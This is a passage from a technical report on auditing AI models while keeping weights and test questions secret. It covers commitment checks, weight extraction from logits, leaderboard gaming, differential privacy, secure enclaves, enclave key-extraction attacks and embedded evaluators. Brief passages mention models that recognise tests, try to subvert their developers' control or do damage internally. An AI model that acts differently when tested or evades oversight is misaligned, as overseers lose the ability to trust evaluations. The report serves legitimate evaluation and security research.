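*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem in a related setting. Its system, Arc, audits models that several organisations have trained together on secret data. For example, several banks might train a model to predict who will repay a loan. A customer can later request an audit of a prediction they received, which might check whether the model would treat a similar applicant the same way, or identify which bank's data influenced the decision most. Training has finished by then, so the banks and the model's owner have to enter their data again, and any of them could enter different data.

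Arc therefore gives the customer a receipt with each prediction. The receipt contains commitments to the training data, the model, the customer's data and the result, and signatures from the parties. In the audit, each party has to show that its inputs match the receipt.

The obvious way to do this is to recompute the hash inside the secure computation, but hash functions consist largely of operations that are slow on shared numbers. Arc uses a polynomial instead. In an audit of an AI model, a developer with the weights 3 and 5 would treat them as the coefficients of

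$$g(z) = 3z + 5z^2$$

and commit to this polynomial with a scheme that allows it to prove the value of $g$ at a single point without revealing the coefficients. The check then has four steps.

1. The developer picks a random mask, say 10, commits to it, and enters it into the secure computation together with the weights.
2. The parties jointly draw a random number $z$, say 2.
3. Each party computes its share of 10 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 4. This takes no messages, because they only multiply shares by known numbers and add them up. They then reveal the total, 36.
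4. The developer proves that the committed polynomial and the committed mask add up to 36 at $z = 2$.

If the developer had entered 3 and 6, the total would have been 40, and the proof would have failed. Two different lists of $d$ weights can give the same total for at most $d$ values of $z$. The parties draw $z$ from about $2^{250}$ numbers, so a substitution would almost certainly be detected. The developer has to commit to the mask before it learns $z$, because otherwise it could enter a mask of 6 to cancel the difference.

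The auditor can use the same check to show that it entered the questions it committed to. The secure computation can also test whether each question consists of valid tokens, which would rule out invented inputs like those used to extract the linear model's weights.

Lycklama and colleagues measured how much their check adds to secure training by three semi-honest parties on a fast network:

| Model | Weights | Training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing |
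|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Digit classifier | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Photograph classifier | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

For a single prediction, the check takes at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but no more than a few minutes for BERT. In a test with many questions, the parties could check the weights once and reuse their shares. The receipts take up 720 bytes per prediction, however large the model is.

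Arc can't stop a party from quitting the audit, but it lets the other parties learn who caused the failure. Lycklama and colleagues consider this essential, because otherwise a party could block every audit without consequences.

### What malicious security costs

Once the inputs are fixed, the parties still have to make sure that neither deviates during the computation. A common method adds a tag to every shared value, equal to the value multiplied by a secret key that neither party knows. If the key is 7 and the value is 5, the tag is 35, and the parties hold shares of both numbers. A party that adds 1 to its share of the value would also have to add 7 to its share of the tag to avoid detection, but it can only guess the key. The parties do each multiplication twice, once for the values and once for the tags, and check the tags before they reveal a result.

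Lycklama and colleagues use a version of this method for three parties and assume that at most one of them cheats. They chose three because protocols for two parties are slower. Even with three parties, they did not try to train BERT with malicious security over a slow network, which they call beyond the current state of the art.

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and colleagues, 2025) is a two-party system that lets a model's owner judge whether someone else's data would improve the model. It protects both parties against malicious behaviour. Excluding preparation, it takes 45 seconds for a small digit classifier and up to 15 minutes for models with millions of weights. It achieves these times by using secure computation only for the first layers. The data owner receives the weights of the middle layers and runs them, and the model's owner runs the rest. Each party proves in zero knowledge that it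 did its part correctly. The model's owner may also substitute a smaller model trained to imitate the original.

An audit could hardly use these shortcuts, because the developer would have to hand over part of its model and the auditor would have to send the developer intermediate values that may reveal something about the questions. Wong and colleagues accept this second leak for images if an attacker's reconstruction looks different enough from the original. The auditor would also learn little about rare failures from an imitation.

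A developer who runs a language model under full encryption could instead prove each operation on the ciphertexts. If the proofs slowed the computation by the same factor as Sable slows ordinary inference, the benchmark that took 559 days on one GPU would take more than 60 years.

Checking a sample afterwards would take less computation. Both parties commit to their inputs and run the test with semi-honest private inference. They then draw 100 of the 1,000 questions at random. The auditor opens its commitments to these questions, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights give the recorded answers. If 5% of the answers had been tampered with, a sample of 100 would miss this at most 0.6% of the time, as with TRUCE's inspector. At the speeds above, the proofs would take less than half an hour.

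This would use up a tenth of the benchmark, and it would do little against an auditor who can extract weights with a few malformed messages. The encrypted run and the proof would also have to use exactly the same version of the model. At present they don't, because Cachemir's polynomials and the whole-number arithmetic of Sable and FlashProve can give slightly different results, so even an honest developer could fail the check.

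### The model that users get and the value of the test

A proof about a test shows that a model with the committed weights exists and earned the score. The developer could still serve a different model. Qu, Sun and colleagues note in *zkGPT* that providers may deploy smaller models to save money. South and colleagues worry that a developer could train a model to be safe at some loss of performance, report its results, and then serve the version without the safety training.

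They suggest that users challenge the provider to prove individual answers with the committed weights. If the provider uses another model for 10% of 5,000 answers, and users challenge 1% of the answers at random, the chance that they challenge none from the other model is less than 1%. But a proof made afterwards shows only that the committed model can produce the answer, not that the provider used it at the time. Challenges also provide no evidence about the answers given to users who never make them, or about models that a developer uses only internally.

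A model's behavior depends on its weights, the hidden instructions the provider adds to the user's text, and the provider's rule for picking each token. Song's design commits to all three. If an audit fixes only the weights, the developer can use more cautious instructions during the test than afterwards.

A proof also cannot show that the test is a good one. A commitment can fix bad questions as well as good ones, which is why TRUCE has an inspector look at a sample. South and colleagues also point out that a developer could train a model specifically to do well on a known benchmark and then serve that same model. Every proof would be valid, but the score would give little information about how the model behaves on anything else.

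## What test scores reveal over repeated tests

At least one party learns the test result, even if both enter the agreed model and questions and follow the protocol exactly. How much the result reveals depends on its form and the number of tests.

### How many bits a result can carry

A score out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most $\log_2 1001$ bits, or just under 10. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up 128 billion bits. An auditor who received only scores would need about 13 billion tests to collect that many bits, even if every bit were useful.

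This limit holds whatever questions the auditor chooses, as long as the protocol releases only a whole number from 0 to 1,000. The exact squared error in the linear test could contain hundreds of digits, so one invented test could extract 90 weights. Even rounded scores can expose a very small model. Ten weights of nine digits each contain about 300 bits, and 30 scores could be enough to reveal them.

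Other kinds of output carry much more. The table gives upper limits for a test with 1,000 questions and 500-token answers, using Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens:

| What the auditor receives | Bits at most |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 |
| A score out of 1,000 | 10 |
| A right or wrong mark for each question | 1,000 |
| The text of the answers | 8.5 million |
| The probability of every possible token at every step, with 16 bits each | 1 trillion |

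Real text carries far less information than its limit, because most words are easy to predict from the ones before. Even at the limit, the auditor would need about 15,000 such tests to receive as much data as the weights contain. If the tests return token probabilities, the output of a single test is larger than the weights.

### Recovering weights from a model's outputs

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state, by a table of weights. This produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. Since the vocabulary is much larger than $h$, the logits can't all vary independently.

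Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the vocabulary has three tokens with logits $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Three prompts might give the logits (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 8). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so an outsider can tell that the hidden state has only two numbers. With enough lists of logits, the outsider can also work out the last layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates in the hidden state that leaves every output the same.

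Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two commercial models, OpenAI's ada and babbage, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. Because a log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, they could subtract the reference token's log-probability and the bias from each token's log-probability to get its logit relative to the reference.

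Recovering the layer cost about \$4 for ada and \$12 for babbage, and showed that their hidden states contain 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden state, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the whole layer of the cheaper version would cost \$2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden state at about 4,096, for less than \$1,000.

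The last layer is a small part of the model, with about 525 million of the eight billion weights in Llama-3-8B. Still, this was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model of this kind.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding queries that use both a bias and log-probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. Removing log-probabilities altogether doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker can still adjust the biases and see which token ranks first, which takes about four queries per logit. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits instead. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), by 2025 OpenAI was the only major provider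 that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

Private inference can reopen this leak. With Cachemir, the auditor sees every logit at each step. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that reveals so much. After nine 500-token answers, the auditor would have more than the 4,096 lists of logits it needs to recover the last layer of Llama-3-8B. The small errors in approximate encryption probably wouldn't prevent this. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) could still find the size of a toy model's hidden state when the noise was about as large as the logits, although the recovered weights became less accurate. AR-HE avoids the leak because it picks the token under encryption.

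The layers below are much harder to recover. Khilar points out that many different sets of inner weights produce identical outputs. In the toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table could change without affecting any output. This offers limited protection, because a thief has no use for weights that never affect an output. Even for the last layer, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that reducing the remaining ambiguity to a rotation would cost \$150,000 in queries for gpt-3.5-turbo and \$16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. With known methods, the computation for the larger model would then take thousands of years.

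Attackers who can reach the inner layers directly do much better. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered the approximate directions of the weights in one layer of small image models with 8,193 queries. Zheng, Chen and Dong (December 2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete block of about a million weights with fewer than one query for every two weights. In both attacks, the attacker chooses the numbers that enter the layer or block and reads the numbers that come out, which a text interface does not allow. An auditor that asks for activations has part of this access, as does a malicious auditor that alters its shares between the layers of a hybrid protocol.

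An attacker who only wants to copy a model's behavior doesn't need its weights. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes recovering a model's components from copying its abilities, which an attacker can do by training another model on its answers. Log-probabilities make copying easier. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model from its logits if the model's table of log-probabilities, with one row per context, is close to a table of low rank. Language models appear to have this property in practice.

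### What the developer learns about the test

A model's outputs also reveal information about its inputs. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies a party that knows a model's weights but sees only its predictions on another party's data. For a linear classifier with $c$ classes, the predicted probabilities give $c - 1$ equations, so with eleven classes a developer could solve for ten of the auditor's features. For language models, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reconstructs a hidden prompt from log-probabilities. An auditor who wants to keep its questions secret should therefore hide the output for each question from the developer.

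The total score is enough if the developer can take the test often. Suppose a test has five true-or-false questions, and the correct answers are true, false, true, true and false. The developer starts with "true" for every question and then flips one answer at a time:

| Answers submitted | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| T T T T T | 3 | Three of the correct answers are "true" |
| F T T T T | 2 | The first is "true" |
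| T F T T T | 4 | The second is "false" |
| T T F T T | 2 | The third is "true" |
| T T T F T | 2 | The fourth is "true" |

The developer has now found all three "true" answers, so the fifth must be "false". This method needs as many scores as there are questions. A better choice of flips needs fewer, but 1,000 questions still require at least 101 scores, because the answers contain 1,000 bits and each score provides less than 10 bits.

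In a private test, the developer can't see the questions, so it can't choose which answer to change. But it can change how the model answers questions on a whole topic. If a variant that refuses every chemistry question scores 40 points lower, the developer learns that the test contains 40 chemistry questions that the original answered correctly, and so knows which topic to train on.

Random changes can also raise a test score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that got at least half right, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With 1,000 submissions on 4,000 two-way questions, the vote gets about 61% right. On new questions the attacker would still get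 about 50%, having learned nothing about the subject.

### Twenty-seven variants on one leaderboard

Developers can also benefit from repeated tests without deliberately attacking the test. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard let developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image tasks.

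The highest of many scores is too high on average, because it is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at the model developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the scores of the identical copies are within each other's margins of error. They are, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that error. The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The margins for the identical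 copies are about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 if they are ordinary 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high. Any further gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

Singh and colleagues propose a limit of three variants at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants but marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. New votes remove the bias because they were not used to choose the winner. An auditor can do the same by keeping a second set of questions for the final score.

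### Limiting what repeated scores reveal

The simplest remedy is to give the score only to the auditor. If the auditor holds the decryption key, as in the linear test, the developer learns nothing from the protocol. It still learns one bit per test from the auditor's decision to approve or reject each variant. Withholding the results also prevents the developer from fixing the problems that the test found.

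Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 10 points out of 1,000 and the best score so far is 700. Flipping one answer changes the true score to 699 or 701, but the developer still sees 700. If a model scores 716, the mechanism reports 720.

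With ordinary scores, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number. Blum and Hardt tried their random-answer attack on an ordinary leaderboard and on a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, using 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition through the Ladder, the ranking barely changed.

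The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor should therefore keep one ladder per developer rather than one per model. The Ladder is also a poor way to report safety, because a variant that does worse than its predecessor gets the predecessor's score. The auditor would have to keep the real score and act on it.

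The auditor can also add noise to the scores. Differential privacy requires that replacing one question changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. The auditor can meet this requirement with noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, whose probability density falls by a factor of $e$ for every $b$ points away from zero. Replacing one question changes the true score by at most one point, so a single test has $\varepsilon = 1/b$. The factors multiply over repeated tests, so $B$ tests have

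$$\varepsilon = \frac{B}{b}.$$

With a scale of 10 points and 20 tests, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the factor is about 7.4. A developer who starts out 50% sure of the answer to a true-or-false question can end up at most 88% sure, even if it knows every other answer. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 points. For a model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, this is about as much as the score would vary with a different random choice of questions. After 100 tests, $\varepsilon$ would be 10, and the guarantee would give almost no protection.

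Differential privacy therefore needs a fixed budget of tests. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that makes the budget last longer. It compares each result on the hidden data with the result on data the developer already has, and uses some of the budget only when the two differ by more than a threshold.

A budget also helps without noise. Three scores carry at most 30 bits, and the best of three is much less inflated than the best of 27. The auditor has to count all of a developer's tests together, because changing a single weight produces a new model with a new commitment.

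### When the auditor has to read the answers

These remedies work for tests that produce a numerical score. To judge whether a model is safe, an auditor often has to read its answers, for example to see whether an agent misled its user or a refusal was sensible. The answers to 1,000 prompts can carry almost a million times as many bits as the score, and they are what someone would need to train a copy of the model.

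The parties could have another language model grade the answers under encryption and release only the total. The auditor would then be unable to tell whether the model had graded them correctly. The auditor could also read a random sample of the answers, but could easily miss rare failures. If five of 1,000 answers are dangerous and the auditor reads 50, it has a 77% chance of seeing none of the five. If the auditor finds a dangerous answer and the developer disputes the finding, the auditor may have to reveal the question.

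## What real audits use: enclaves and trusted staff

In 2026, two outside organisations tested one of Google's language models without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes these tests as the first of their kind. Both sides sent their secrets into an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read. Inside the enclave, the processor works on ordinary numbers rather than encrypted ones, so the model runs only a few percent slower, while the two-party software that Rajore and colleagues timed took 230 times as long.

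### How an enclave replaces the third person

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. The method that Trask and colleagues describe then works as follows.

1. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
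2. Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. Together, these hashes identify all the software in the enclave.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes. This is the attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created and a random number chosen by whoever asked for the report.
4. The developer and the auditor each check the signature, the random number and the hashes. If everything matches, they send their secrets over a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.
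5. The software runs the test, releases the result that both parties agreed to, and shuts down.

The random number stops the operator from presenting an old report. The enclave's public key stops the operator from showing a genuine report from one machine while receiving the secrets on another.

An auditor cannot tell from a hash what the software does. To find out, someone has to read the public source code, build the program from it and get the same hash, which is possible only if the build process always produces exactly the same file. One outsider who rebuilds the software and publishes a different hash is enough to reveal a substitution. The source code for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, is not public, so both parties have to trust the manufacturer for those.

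The software must also be secure enough that someone who has read its code can trust it. For example, if it let an administrator log in, the administrator could change it after the chip had signed the report. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled.

This is enough to solve Yao's problem of the two millionaires. They agree on a short program that takes their bank balances, reports which is larger and deletes both. An AI test is harder because each side also wants to hide some of its code. The developer's code can reveal how the model works, and the auditor's code can reveal how the auditor grades the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. The enclave's software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays. None of these functions can send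 data over the network, so the developer's hidden code can't send the questions back to the developer.

But the list does not control what goes into the result. If the auditor's hidden code can read the weights, it could report an accuracy of 0.7120000018. The developer might take this for 71.2% with a rounding error, but the last two digits encode a weight of 1.8. The developer should therefore insist on a result with a fixed form, such as the number of correct answers.

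The attestation doesn't cover the weights either, because they arrive after the chip has signed the report. A developer could upload a more cautious model than the one it sells. To prevent this, the enclave's software can hash the weights as they arrive and compare the hash with a published commitment. This takes far less work than a zero-knowledge proof.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, without using any real secrets. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first GPU with this kind of protection.

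Each organisation kept its real material on its own server, next to an invented version with the same format. A researcher could write and try out the test using the invented versions. The real model and questions went to the enclave only after both organisations had reviewed and approved the code.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. A five-row test on a tiny model was bound to run quickly, but faster hardware would not shorten the time spent agreeing. Participants said they wanted something like a web browser's padlock icon to show that the enclave was sound, so that they would not have to go through the technical details. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless with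 GPT-2 but would be a problem with a secret model.

### The 2026 pilots

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests with real secrets on August 27, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. One auditor, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The other auditor, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

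The enclave for the AILuminate test ran on Google's cloud, on one machine with an Intel processor and an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues give the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, the auditor gathers its prompts and grading code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
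3. Both ask the enclave for its signed hash.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload an invented version of its material for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material and its code, with some parts blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each reads the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they have agreed.

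The secrets enter the enclave in the fifth step, before the parties have approved the code, but the enclave runs nothing until both approve it.

According to Trask and colleagues, the method adds less than 5% to the computing time. They did not measure this in the pilots but took the figure from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the GPU and has an interest in a low number. Independent measurements are of the same order, though. Rajore and colleagues, for example, found 1% for Llama-2-7B. Even at 7%, an enclave would add only about half an hour to the benchmark of 1,000 prompts with 500-token answers, which would take 559 days under encryption.

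AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. The answers therefore left the enclave as text, whereas Trask and colleagues' general design sends the auditor only summary statistics. This revealed little in the pilot, because anyone can buy answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through Google's API. With an unreleased model, the same arrangement would give the auditor answers it could use to train a copy.

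The pilots show that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets. But Trask and colleagues report no scores, so an outsider learns nothing about how safe the model is, or whether it does worse on unseen prompts than on public ones.

### How much the pilots depended on Google

Trask and colleagues admit three gaps in the protection. Google's code for running Gemini relies partly on functions that are not open source, and replacing them would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not check all of the code. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

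The security argument assumes that the cloud provider and the hardware maker will not work together against the enclave's users. In the pilots, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from which the auditors wanted to hide their prompts, so the auditors relied on it for the building, the operating system, part of the code and the attestation check. With enough effort, Google might have been able to read the prompts without Intel's help.

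Nothing suggests that Google tried to extract the test questions, and the pilots still improved on an ordinary test through an API, where prompts can leak by accident. To get the questions out of the enclave, someone at Google would have had to deliberately attack the company's own product. Like the semi-honest protocols, the pilots therefore protected the questions well against accidents but less well against a developer who wants to cheat.

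The parties could have reduced this dependence by renting the enclave from another company, since the method works on any cloud with the right hardware. But that company's staff would have had physical access to a machine that held Google's weights.

### Tests that look inside the model

Auditors may also want to record a model's activations, for example to train a probe. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a design for this by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Tools inside the enclave let the auditor capture activations, change them during a run, see which parts of a model handle each token, and compute how the output depends on the input. Separate controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used.

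Pour Demain tried the tools on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Size is therefore not a basic obstacle, but the largest models need many such machines, and Trask and colleagues list support for this as future work. In a larger cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could also reveal something about the model's design.

The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in normal use and by about 33% with the tools attached. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, which the software normally records once and replays with a single instruction. The slowdown is greater with the tools because they copy out activations between operations, so the processor has to send every instruction separately. In an enclave, each instruction crosses an encrypted link to the GPU.

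In a second set of timings, apparently for another model, a run took 0.445 seconds without the enclave or the tools, 1.567 seconds with the tools alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. The tools alone made the run 3.5 times as long, which accounts for most of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that the tools could avoid part of this slowdown by replaying the recorded sequence for layers the auditor is not looking at.

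The controls on outgoing data matter more than the speed. For a benchmark of 500,000 tokens, the activations from all layers of Llama-3-8B would take up about a trillion bits at 16 bits each, eight times as much as the weights. An auditor that could copy all of them out of the enclave would have much of what it needs to reconstruct parts of the model. The auditor should instead train its probe inside the enclave and take out only the probe's score.

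### Attacks with physical access

Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a report for any machine, including one with no protection. Researchers extracted such keys several times in 2025. The WireTap attack, disclosed in September, obtained a signing key from an older type of Intel enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the equipment cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes.

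A month later, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed another attack, TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Unlike WireTap and a similar attack called Battering RAM, which worked only with an older generation of memory, TEE.fail works with the current one and breaks the newest enclaves from both Intel and AMD. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system.

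The attack works because the memory encryption uses no randomness. Writing the same value to the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. Paillier's scheme avoids this weakness by including a random factor in each encryption, but using new randomness for every memory write would take extra space and time.

Nvidia's protection for GPUs depends on the enclave in the main processor. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads with no enclave protection. An auditor could check every signature and hash correctly and still send its questions to an ordinary computer.

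Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside what their enclaves are meant to withstand. This is reasonable for customers who fear hackers and trust the cloud company to keep its machines physically secure. It is less reassuring for an auditor whose questions are on a machine in the developer's own data centre, because the developer has the physical access the attack requires. The 2026 AILuminate test ran on the type of Intel enclave that TEE.fail broke.

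Attackers can also get in through the software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes breaches at two companies that sell private use of AI models in enclaves. Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. In November 2026, an attacker exploited flaws in the software inside NEAR AI's enclave to run malicious code there. The hardware worked as intended, and the attestation would have correctly identified the flawed software.

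Outsiders who reviewed NEAR AI's software before the attack noticed in August that an administrative function had no password, but they missed the two other flaws that the attacker needed. Public source code is therefore only a partial safeguard, even when people read it. According to Miller, the software behind these services has had only one professional audit, which was in 2025 and covered only part of the software.

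Hardware makers could make physical attacks harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The design would be open source, so that even rival governments could trust it to run private tests of each other's models. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to sacrifice some security.

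### Trusting companies or trusting mathematics

The encrypted protocols depend on certain problems, such as factoring a 925-digit number, being too hard to solve. Bribing an employee would not help solve them, and the attack does not involve physical access to the other party's computer. An enclave is secure only if its manufacturer keeps its certification keys safe, the cloud provider keeps attackers away from the machine, and the two do not collude. Equipment costing under $1,000 has already broken some enclave protections.

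The comparison is less one-sided for a complete audit. Under a semi-honest protocol, an auditor who cheats can read a linear model's weights by sending one invented message. In an enclave, neither party can change the computation once both have approved it, which protects against cheating with almost no extra work. An enclave can also run the developer's model unchanged, without polynomial approximations or whole-number arithmetic.

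The enclave is probably good enough for a benchmark whose answers are only moderately valuable. It is a worse choice for secrets that a government might spend millions to get, such as the weights of the strongest models or questions based on classified information about weapons. For those, both parties would need to control access to the machine, for example by keeping it in a room that neither can enter alone. Even with this added physical security, an enclave would cost far less than encrypted computation.

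### Evaluators inside the company

A benchmark can test only the model the developer submits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses some of the most serious risks. Companies use new models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do damage inside the company. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A double-blind benchmark does not help with any of these problems.

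The alternative is to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

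OpenAI followed with four pilots. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced them on November 16:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, followed by two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
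| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilots appear much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access and must approve the staff Transluce sends, though Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused.

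In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Unlike a double-blind test, these arrangements protect the company's secrets but not the evaluators', because both the weights and the evaluators' work stay on the company's machines. If METR's staff type a secret test question into a laptop that Anthropic provides, they have to trust Anthropic not to look. Transluce can run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, but on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. An embedded evaluator that wants to keep a benchmark secret still needs an enclave or encrypted computation for that part of its work.

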